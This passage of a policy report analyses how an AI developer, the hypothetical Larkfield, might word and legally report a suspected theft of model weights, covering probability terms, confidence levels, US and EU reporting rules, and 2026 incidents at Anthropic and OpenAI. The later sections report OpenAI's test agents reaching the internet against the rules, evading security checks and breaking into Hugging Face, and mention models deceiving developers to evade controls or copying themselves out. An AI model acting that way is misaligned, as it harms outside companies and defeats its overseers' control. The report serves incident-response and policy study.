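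The UK government prefers words because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence behind it. This worry is reasonable, but a recipient who has to decide whether to act needs to know where the estimate lies within the range a phrase covers. Larkfield's threshold for a confidential notice was about 11% after allowing for lost trust and leaks. "Very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so it could describe a suspicion on either side of that threshold. "Unlikely" has the same problem for a public alert, because the 33% threshold falls in the middle of its range.

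A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes the opposite complaint, that the seven-band scale is too cumbersome and analysts seldom use it. The contributor recalls debates about whether an event was likely or very likely when the customer needed to know only that it was likely. Many briefings will need no more precision than that. Cumbersomeness is less of a problem for a developer that already has an estimate, because saying "47%" on the phone takes no longer than saying "roughly even chance".

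### How readers interpret the words

Climate scientists use a similar scale in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Budescu and colleagues have repeatedly asked members of the public what the terms in those reports mean. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) summarises the studies, one of which sampled people in 24 countries. Readers understood the terms better when the numbers appeared in the same sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)".

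Readers often misunderstood the terms even when they had the definitions. In the 2014 study, the range that readers gave for a term overlapped with the official range by an average of 18.5% when they had a table of definitions, and by 33.6% when the numbers were in the text.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed a similar test of the American scale in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*. In this online experiment, 924 adults read eight statements from US intelligence reports and estimated the probability the writers had in mind. Some had no guide to the probability terms, some could open the official table, and some saw the official range in brackets after each term.

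Mandel and Irwin's own experiment had 1,202 participants from the United States and Canada. Each read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. The table below shows how often readers' best estimates fell within the official range. The experiments used different scales and terms, so the formats can be compared only within each column.

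| What readers saw | US scale | NATO scale |
|---|---|---|
| Words, with no guide to their meaning | 60% | Not tested |
| Words, with a table of definitions | 67% | 40% |
| Words with the range beside them | 83% | 69% |
| The range alone | Not tested | 69% |

Adding numbers to the text clearly helped, but adding words to the numbers did not, at least on this measure. A separate table of definitions, which is roughly what intelligence agencies rely on, gave only a small improvement on the US scale. "Unlikely" had the worst results there, with only 55% of best estimates in range, although its band is as wide as any other.

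In the NATO experiment, 37% of the people who saw only words answered within one point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. As a result, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people used "50%" to mean "don't know". An official at CISA should do better than the average participant, since people with stronger numerical skills gave answers closer to the scale. But a notice may also reach a manager at a DNA manufacturer who has never seen an intelligence report.

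If Larkfield writes "very unlikely (5–20%)" in its notice, readers may mistake the range in brackets, which is the official definition of the term, for Larkfield's own estimate. Mandel and Irwin suggest that agencies could drop the words and report the analyst's own range. Larkfield could do the same, or keep the term and put its own estimate beside it.

Numbers also make it harder to distort an estimate. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people chose between numbers and words to convey an estimate, and used words strategically to persuade their readers. Larkfield's lawyers, who would like the incident to sound minor, could defend "a remote possibility" more easily than a numerical probability.

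Clear wording is of limited use if the estimates are poor. Mandel and Irwin cite research on intelligence analysts' forecasts, including a 2014 study by Mandel and Barnes, that found substantial underconfidence. Underconfident forecasters keep their probabilities too close to 50%, so likely events happen more often than they predicted and unlikely ones less often. This is fairly reassuring, because the analysts knew more than they claimed. But Larkfield's security team has no record of past estimates to check, so the research offers little reassurance about its judgments.

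### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies also report how much confidence they have in a judgment. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, while confidence is the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

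Suppose an informant tells an agency that a hacking group has bought a stolen AI model. The group is known to want one, so an analyst puts the chance that the claim is true at 70%. But the agency has no other source and can't find out how the informant knows, so the analyst should have low confidence in that estimate. By contrast, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

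Low confidence means that new evidence could change the estimate a lot. Larkfield should have low confidence in its 47% because the figure depends heavily on a guessed base rate of theft. Low confidence is a reason to keep investigating, and for defenders to start with precautions they can easily reverse. It isn't a reason to withhold a warning, because the formula for deciding whether to warn uses only the likelihood.

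In practice, the likelihood and confidence scales are hard to separate. In a 2019 paper that the US government released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, found that confidence levels confused both analysts and their readers. They wrote that the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence, and that agencies define the confidence levels differently. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most intelligence products.

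The researchers also gave an example of a nonsensical combination, in which an analyst has low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. Evidence that weak can't support near-certainty. A developer that writes "almost certain" and "low confidence" about the same theft should lower the probability or explain what else supports it.

Senior officials found it especially confusing when analysts put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, and ODNI's directive now forbids this in analytic products. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that such standards grew out of the views of influential insiders and have only a loose basis in decision science. A developer can use the distinction between likelihood and confidence without relying on the labels. Explaining in a notice which facts are missing will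 be more useful than writing only "low confidence".

### The CIA and the origin of COVID-19

On 25 January 2025, the CIA released a judgment on whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a research-related incident or spread naturally from animals. According to HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025), a spokesperson said the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin "is more likely than a natural origin". The agency also said that both explanations remained plausible.

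That sentence combines a likelihood with a confidence level, which ODNI's directive forbids in analytic products. The likelihood is also vague, because "more likely" could mean anything above 50% if these are the only two explanations. HealthDay called a lab leak the "likely" origin, which on the US scale would mean at least 55%.

The Daily Mail left out the uncertainty in its headline, "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab" (quoted in Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?*). A reader could make the opposite mistake and take "low confidence" to mean that the CIA thought a lab leak unlikely, when the agency thought it the better of the two explanations.

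The CIA's low confidence suggests that the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory" (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). The agency had no new intelligence and changed its mind after reanalysing what it had. Yet Senator Tom Cotton welcomed the judgment that a lab leak was "the most plausible explanation" and said the most important thing now was to "make China pay". The CIA could have been clearer by giving a rough probability in one sentence and describing the weaknesses of the evidence in the next. Headlines might still have overstated the judgment, but careful readers would have had less to guess.

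### Grading the source and the information

Confidence depends partly on where the information came from. Kent describes a code that military attachés and others used to grade their reports, such as A-2 or C-3. The letter grades the reliability of the source. The number grades the content:

1. another reliable or independent source confirms it
2. likely to be true
3. "possibly true"
4. open to doubt
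5. likely to be false
6. no basis for a judgment

The code rates the source and the claim separately because a reliable source can pass on a false story and an unreliable one can be right. Kent disliked "possibly true" as a midpoint because he wanted "possible" to mean that nobody could give odds. The numbers also mix two measures, since 1 describes how well a claim is corroborated, while 2 to 5 describe how probable it is.

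ODNI's current directive asks analysts to describe the quality of their sources. They should consider how complete and recent the information is, whether the source had access to it, and whether someone may be trying to deceive them. A description takes longer to read than a grade such as "C-3", but it also gives the reasons for the grade.

Grading each claim separately might have prevented the false report of a hacked water pump in Illinois. The repairman had a log entry showing a login from Russia, which the utility could have confirmed, but he had no special knowledge of why the pump had failed. If the login had been graded 1 and the sabotage 6, readers would have known which claim to trust.

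The same approach applies to Larkfield's evidence. The company can rerun the comparison to confirm that the server's answers differed from the trusted server's, but Thursday's software update makes the monitor less reliable as evidence of theft. The login record is stronger if a second system also recorded the login. The storage logs are the weakest source, because an intruder may have altered them.

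### When US agencies must warn a potential victim

Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in July 2015, a US intelligence agency that has "credible and specific information" about an imminent threat to kill, kidnap or seriously injure someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them (Federation of American Scientists, *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons*, 2015). The duty covers both Americans and foreigners, and it includes threats against institutions and places.

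The quoted test doesn't set a minimum probability. "Credible" refers to the quality of the information, and "specific" means the agency knows enough about the threat for a warning to be useful. A well-sourced report of a plot could qualify even if the plot would probably fail. This fits the cost-loss rule, because a private warning to one person has little downside and could save a life.

The duty to warn has broad exceptions. An agency needn't warn someone who already knows of the threat, or give a warning that would unduly endanger its staff, sources, methods or operations. It can also protect a source by delivering the warning anonymously. In 1995, a CIA team in northern Iraq posed as State Department staff when it went to warn an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. Federal law now also requires agencies to tell the FBI about warnings to people inside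 the United States (U.S. Code, *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*).

The directive wouldn't require anyone to warn defenders about Larkfield on Wednesday, because Larkfield isn't an intelligence agency and its evidence doesn't point to a victim or a planned attack. Even a known plan to misuse the model might not trigger the duty to warn. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), a post on a national security blog, raised the question of how far the duty covers hacking. An attack on a hospital's equipment that could kill patients would fit the directive's wording much better than the theft of the hospital's files.

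The "specific" half of the test is the more useful one for a developer. Larkfield can't name a victim, but it can say which model may have been stolen, what that model does well and which precautions would help. If it waited until it could name a target, most defenders would get no warning before the first attack.

### Two model notices

Larkfield could send the first notice on Monday, when the chance of theft is 8% given the monitor's alert. That is below the 11% threshold, so we assume that CISA has agreed to accept tentative reports in confidence, which reduces the harm from a false alarm.

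> **Unexplained monitor alert at Larkfield**
> Confidential. Monday, 5 pm.
>
> Over the weekend, answers from a server running Larkfield's strongest model differed from a trusted server's more often than normal. A software update last Thursday may be the cause. Larkfield has disconnected the server and saved its logs, but has not yet tested the update or checked recent logins. It is very unlikely (about 8%) that someone copied the model's weights, assuming that thieves steal weights through 1 in 1,000 comparable servers. Larkfield has low confidence in this estimate because the update may have made false alarms more common and the assumed rate of theft is a guess. Larkfield asks that you name an analyst it can call at any hour and check whether other developers have reported similar alerts. It does not suggest warning anyone else yet. It will send its next report on Tuesday at 5 pm, after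 it tests the software update.

The second is the notice that Larkfield should send on Wednesday evening, after it finds the misused credential and fails to reach the engineer.

> **Unexplained login to machines that store model weights**
> Confidential. Wednesday, 7 pm.
>
> On Saturday night, someone used an engineer's credential to log in to the machines that store the weights of Larkfield's strongest model. The engineer was on a flight without internet access, and Larkfield has not yet reached them. The storage logs have a six-hour gap after the login. The credential also opens a server that set off a monitor alert on Monday, and a test did not show whether a software update caused that alert. Larkfield has found no record of copying and no copy outside the company. There is a roughly even chance (about 47%) that someone copied the weights. The figure would be 8% if such thefts were ten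 times rarer than Larkfield assumes, and 90% if they were ten times more common. Confidence in this estimate is low because logs are missing and the rate of such thefts is uncertain. A harmless explanation for the login would lower the estimate sharply, and a record of a large transfer would raise it. Larkfield is using the model to search major software vendors' products for flaws and will send each vendor its own results. It asks recipients to help it contact these vendors in confidence and not to issue a public alert yet. Larkfield will send its next update on Thursday at noon, then one every weekday until the forensic report arrives in three weeks.

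Both notices give the evidence before the conclusion, so a CISA analyst can disagree with Larkfield's estimate and still use its facts. The second also names the discoveries that would change the judgment, as ODNI advises. For example, if CISA already knows that the same intruder has broken into two other developers' systems, it can raise the assumed rate of theft and recalculate.

### Does "very unlikely" hide a grave risk?

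An 8% chance that a thief has a powerful model is serious, and by the earlier figures a confidential notice would avert an expected $16 million of damage. But an official who reads "very unlikely" in the first notice may reasonably conclude that nothing needs doing.

Kent saw this problem in his own table. In a footnote, he considered an important event with a 30% chance of being real. An analyst who followed the table and called it "improbable" would probably sound far more dismissive than intended. Kent's solution was to use a few more words. Elsewhere, he reminded readers that "unlikely" also meant about a one in four chance that the event would happen.

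Words like these also imply advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than the probability itself, while numeric probabilities did the opposite. "Very unlikely" can therefore sound like advice to do nothing, which Larkfield doesn't intend.

The phrase "very unlikely" helps an agency with many reports decide which to take up first. If every developer left it out and described the worst case instead, the agency would soon discount all their reports. In its directive, ODNI keeps the standard terms but also tells analysts that examining alternatives is particularly important when an improbable event could have a large impact.

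Larkfield isn't bound by the directive, so it could drop "very unlikely" and write, "There is about a 1 in 12 chance that someone copied the weights and can run the model without its safeguards." Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that readers would understand the probability just as well without the phrase. But readers may not act on a number alone. LeClerc found that most students ignored a 31% chance of a damaging freeze. The request for a named analyst matters more than the choice between "very unlikely" and "1 in 12", because CISA can agree to the request without first deciding whether 8% is a lot.

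Larkfield should also ask CISA to keep the number if CISA passes the notice on. An intelligence agency writing up the suspicion in its own report would have to use the standard terms, and a reader who saw only "very unlikely" couldn't tell whether Larkfield meant 6% or 19%.

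## When AI laws require a report of suspected weight theft

Larkfield would send both those notices voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but they cover a weight theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. A bill in Congress would remove that condition, and an EU code of practice calls for developers to report stolen weights within five days.

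### The five texts and their status

The three state laws and the bill apply to developers of "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. We assume that Larkfield's strongest model qualifies.

California's SB 53 is the only one of the state laws already in force. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, listed it in January among the rules that governed American developers.

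New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals and replaces the first version, but many summaries still describe that earlier, broader version.

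Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

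The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter, and say enforcement starts in August 2026. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the code's final text on an unofficial website.

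The table compares what each text requires when someone may have stolen a model's weights.

| | Triggering event | Evidence that starts the deadline | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
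| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | The developer determines that the incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, with or without harm | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
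| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

The four American texts also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### The harm condition in the state laws

All three states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define the term in the same words. California's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers exfiltration of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

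The deadline in New York's RAISE Act starts when a developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred. That standard seems to suit a company in Larkfield's position, but for stolen weights the belief must cover the injury as well as the theft. If Larkfield found a complete record of the transfer on Wednesday evening, it would know that its weights were gone and would still have nothing to report under the Act.

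Suppose that three weeks later, a cyberattack on a hospital injures a patient. Larkfield still puts the chance of theft at 47%, and thinks that if the weights were stolen, there is a 50% chance the thief used the model in the attack. The chance of a reportable incident is then about 24%, and it is hard to say that Larkfield reasonably believes one occurred. For that, the company would need good evidence of a theft, an injury and a connection between them, and it may never have all three.

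The delay also defeats the purpose of a warning. By the earlier figures, a notice is useless after 50 days. If a thief spent two months preparing an attack, the developer would have no duty to report until after those 50 days had passed.

The states' 24-hour rule also doesn't cover a theft that has hurt nobody so far, even if it is likely to kill people next week. The rule applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, so the event must already be a critical safety incident. A theft that has injured one person and threatens others would qualify.

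The definition also includes one category that requires no injury, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Larkfield might therefore have to tell the state if it found that its own model had used the engineer's credential to copy itself to an outside server, but it wouldn't have to if a foreign spy had used the credential to copy the model there.

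### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act lists unauthorised access to weights, and their modification or exfiltration, as critical safety incidents without mentioning harm. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

The word "access" would matter more to Larkfield than "exfiltration". It is debatable whether a 47% chance of theft amounts to a reasonable belief. But if the engineer confirms that the login wasn't theirs, Larkfield would have strong evidence of unauthorised access. As under the GDPR, it would probably have to report by Saturday afternoon, even if it thought copying was less likely than not.

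The bill would also cover models that customers have never used, because it applies to any model above the computing threshold that a company makes available or uses in interstate commerce. A late report could cost the company up to $1 million, with each day counting as a separate violation.

A flaw in the bill is that a developer may need firmer evidence for the 24-hour report than for the less urgent 72-hour one. The 24-hour rule begins when the developer "discovers" an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, while the 72-hour rule needs only facts that support a reasonable belief. The bill doesn't define "discovers", and courts often assume that different words in neighbouring clauses mean different things. A court might still treat the two standards as equivalent, and the US health rule counts a breach as discovered once a diligent company would have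 known about it.

This is backwards, because under the cost-loss rule the threshold for a warning should fall as the possible harm rises. If a true notice would prevent $1 billion of damage instead of $200 million, Larkfield's threshold for a confidential notice, including the allowance for leaks and lost trust, drops from about 11% to under 3%. Congress could fix this by using "reasonable belief" in both clauses. Otherwise, a developer that only suspects a life-threatening theft could take three days to report it instead of one. At a 47% chance of theft, the two extra days would cost defenders an expected $3.8 million using the earlier figures, and more if the danger were greater than they assume.

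### How the EU Code treats suspicion

The EU Code defines exfiltration broadly to cover the "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An intruder who opened the files on Larkfield's storage machines would have exfiltrated the weights under this definition, even if no copy left the building.

The standard of evidence is harder to work out. Signatories must report if their model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, or if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. Read literally, the suspicion clause covers the link between the model and the breach, not whether a breach happened. It suits a company that knows about a cyberattack and suspects that its model was involved. It fits Larkfield less well, because Larkfield knows which model is at stake but is unsure whether a theft happened. The law firm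 Latham & Watkins noted that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

A cautious signatory would count its five days from Wednesday and report by Monday. The broad definition also supports reporting by then, because Larkfield can be fairly sure there was unauthorised access without being sure the weights were copied.

The Code is better at specifying what a report should contain than when to send one. New York and Illinois require little more than the date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies. The Code also requires the chain of events, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't have some of this yet, it must say so in the report. The root cause analysis can wait, so developers aren't tempted to settle on an early explanation as Microsoft did.

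Signatories must send updates on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Four weeks is a long wait between updates when a model has been stolen. Larkfield's forensic report might not reach the AI Office until a week after it arrived, so a developer should send updates more often than required.

### Whether the Code reaches unreleased models

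A thief may well prefer an unreleased model, because it is often the developer's most capable one. The Code's signatories commit to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to include the months before release.

But the Code also gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Kodama and Chen quote this exclusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the Act's incident-reporting duties begin only once a model is on the market.

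The two provisions can be partly reconciled. The Code already asks signatories to assess and document a model before they release it, so "lifecycle" could include the development of a model that later goes on sale. The word is much harder to apply to a research model that the company never plans to sell. A signatory that reported the theft of an internal model would be following the spirit of the Code, but the AI Office might struggle to penalise one that didn't report it. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to make the Code's application more coherent. The taskforce would be a good place to settle the question before a theft happens.

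Larkfield's strongest model answers customers' requests, so this gap doesn't affect it if any of those customers are in the EU. The American texts don't have the gap, because the states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone has released it.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the state laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to disclose this. The paper discusses all three laws, though only California's was in force at the time.

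Nobody was hurt, so the incident could qualify only as deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might just have used every available means to complete their task, and the public reports didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they did. In their view, the incident arguably fell outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, since the test measured hacking skills on set tasks and nobody had planned an attack on a real company. They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet because the financial damage was limited.

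Evidence published since then makes deception easier to establish. The Next Web reports that an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies.

The last condition may also be easier to meet than Arnold and Llerena suggest. The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or by evading its developer's control. The agents did both on a smaller scale. It remains unclear how much a small incident reveals about the chance of a large one. The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than it was in July, but in court OpenAI could still have defended not reporting.

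Whether the intrusion had to be reported in Europe depends on which model is considered. OpenAI says the intrusion was driven mainly by an internal research model it had never put on the market, which would place that model outside the AI Act's reporting duty. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was on the EU market at the time, its involvement in a cyberattack could have triggered the Code's five-day reporting deadline, although enforcement was still a few weeks away.

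The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if it causes no harm. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but agents that leave their test environment and break into another company are a fairly clear example.

### Reporting before the facts are known

Arnold and Llerena object that, under the state laws, a developer can't know whether it must report until it has established facts that only an investigation could reveal. They write that "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information". They also point out that if developers report only mass deaths or enormous damage, the government will learn little it wouldn't have heard anyway. They would require developers to report model theft even when it has caused no harm.

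The argument is especially strong for stolen weights, because reports could help establish the base rate of theft, which every developer now must guess. If an agency collected suspicions from every developer, it could see how many later proved real and whether similar logins had appeared at several companies. Under the state laws, nobody collects this information until someone has been hurt.

The main counterargument is that officials would get too many minor reports to handle. Companies raised the same concern about the federal cyber-incident rules. The objection applies to the FRONTIER Act because it has no test of seriousness for access to weights, so an employee who opened a file after their permission had expired might have caused a critical safety incident. The reasonable-belief standard would screen out weak suspicions, such as Larkfield's 8% on Monday, but not minor incidents like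 this one, because the company would often be certain that they had happened.

The number of reports would probably be manageable. If 20 developers each reported five trivial cases a month, the Under Secretary would have to review 1,200 reports a year. At an hour each, the reviews would be less than one full-time job. The greater danger is that a tired analyst would spend no more time on a report like Larkfield's than on a trivial one.

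Arnold and Llerena propose ways to limit the burden of reporting. Only the most severe incidents would need a rapid report, and even then a developer still containing the damage could send a simple notice and add the details later. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, or combine and anonymise them. For weights, it would be sensible to let companies report an employee's expired permission in a quarterly summary if the logs show that nothing left the company, but to require a notice within a day or two if an outsider may have had access. Larkfield's case would need the faster notice because of the missing logs.

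The EU Code's security rules exempt a developer from securing a model if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. The FRONTIER Act could apply the same exemption to reports. A thief who steals such a model gains little that isn't freely available elsewhere, so a warning wouldn't give defenders much to do.

### Who receives a report and who must pass it on

None of the reporting clauses requires the recipient to warn a software vendor, a water company or a DNA manufacturer.

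In New York, the report goes to an office within the financial regulator. The office may send it to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the state's attorney general. Illinois officials may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. California's reporting clause, as Kodama and Chen quote it, names only the Office of Emergency Services. That office at least has experience of warning people, whereas New York's financial regulator may have little idea what a hospital should do about a stolen AI model.

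Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to the Commerce Department, and only staff with a specific need to know would have access to them. The Act's reporting section doesn't require the department to inform CISA. The 24-hour report would go to a law enforcement agency, which could investigate the thief but would be less help to a company that needs to patch its software.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports as well. They could sue a developer that broke the rules, but most couldn't do much about a stolen model, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If all 50 opted in and each had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the total chance of a leak would rise from the 10% assumed earlier to about 46%. Larkfield's threshold for a confidential notice would then rise from about 11% to 28%. Wednesday's suspicion would still be strong enough, but many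 weaker ones wouldn't. Congress could avoid most of this problem by sending the attorneys general a report only after the urgent work is over.

Secrecy laws offer some protection against leaks. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law. IRMI, a publisher of risk-management guidance, explains that New York's similar exemption also covers reports the office passes to other agencies.

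Arnold and Llerena want governments to share reports with whoever can act on them, including vulnerable companies where appropriate. They see the federal government as the natural place to handle threats to national security, since states often lack the expertise. They also note that the EU can share confidential information with countries that have suitable agreements with it. Without such an agreement, a report to the AI Office about an American model might never reach American defenders.

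A developer can send CISA a copy of the mandatory report and name the vendors who need to know. Under the EU Code, it can also use the part of the report that recommends action to the authorities to ask them to inform those vendors.

### Promises, public statements and whistleblowers

The state laws could still affect Larkfield before anyone is hurt. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. This requirement already applies in California and begins in New York in 2027 and Illinois in 2028. If Larkfield promised in its framework to tell CISA within 24 hours of a credible suspicion of theft, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

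This lets a willing developer bind itself so that its lawyers can't reopen the question later, but it also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise very little.

New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield wouldn't break this rule by keeping its suspicion to itself, but it might if it told customers on Thursday that its weights were secure.

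Larkfield's head of security may also have some protection for reporting the danger if the company decides not to call. If staff who manage these risks tell a state or federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, Illinois bars the developer from punishing them. California has a similar rule for employees based there. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but nobody has to have been injured. The danger must come from the developer's own activities, so a court might decide that a theft by an outsider doesn't count, although the definition of catastrophic risk includes how a developer stores its model. Kodama and Chen suggest speaking to a lawyer before disclosing anything, and note that many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations.

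## Incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a restricted Anthropic model without permission. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. These incidents are relevant because all three companies had to decide what to tell each other or the public before they knew what had happened, though neither incident is a known theft of weights.

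### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a model for finding software flaws. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private Discord channel gained access on launch day by guessing the model's web address.

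Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through a vendor's environment, and that it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic didn't claim more than it knew, but its statement gave defenders little to act on. The company didn't confirm the report or describe what the group had asked the model to do. On 27 May, *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still separated known facts from claims that needed verification. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its conclusions or said whether it warned any defenders.

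The case for a warning was weaker than it would be after a theft, because the group could use the model only until Anthropic cut off its access. If a warning about such temporary access would avert $20 million of damage instead of $200 million, the threshold for sending one would rise from about 11% to 57%. Both thresholds assume that a false confidential notice costs about $26 million, as in Larkfield's case, including the cost of leaks and lost trust.

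Anthropic may also have had a better option than a general warning. A developer can normally read the requests people send to a model on its servers. If the group's requests had uncovered a serious flaw in one product, Anthropic could have told only that product's maker.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face timeline

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
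|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the evaluation needn't stop. |
| 5–7 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised system offline, rebuilds it and restarts its evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face. |
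| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the evaluation down. |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials it has found, and the two companies match their evidence. |
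| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts on four other services. |

The staff who handled the June alert correctly traced the activity to one of OpenAI's own evaluations, but that didn't make it harmless. The agents had taken over an internal system the day before. A developer that suspects theft could make the same mistake of treating activity as harmless because its source is known. If Larkfield learns that a scheduled program used the engineer's credential, it still has to check who scheduled the program and what it copied.

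Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July and fixed the weakness it had found, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a different route. A pause helps only if investigators use it to find out what the agents were doing. The leaders who handled the July alert didn't understand the significance of what another team had seen in May.

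On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts that judge these missed signals slightly differently. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says "should have". The second judgment is fairer, because OpenAI's staff had noticed the unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the break-in.

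### Hugging Face's first notice

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. According to Greenblatt, it also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to cut off the agents' access to a customer's machine there. The public notice followed three days later.

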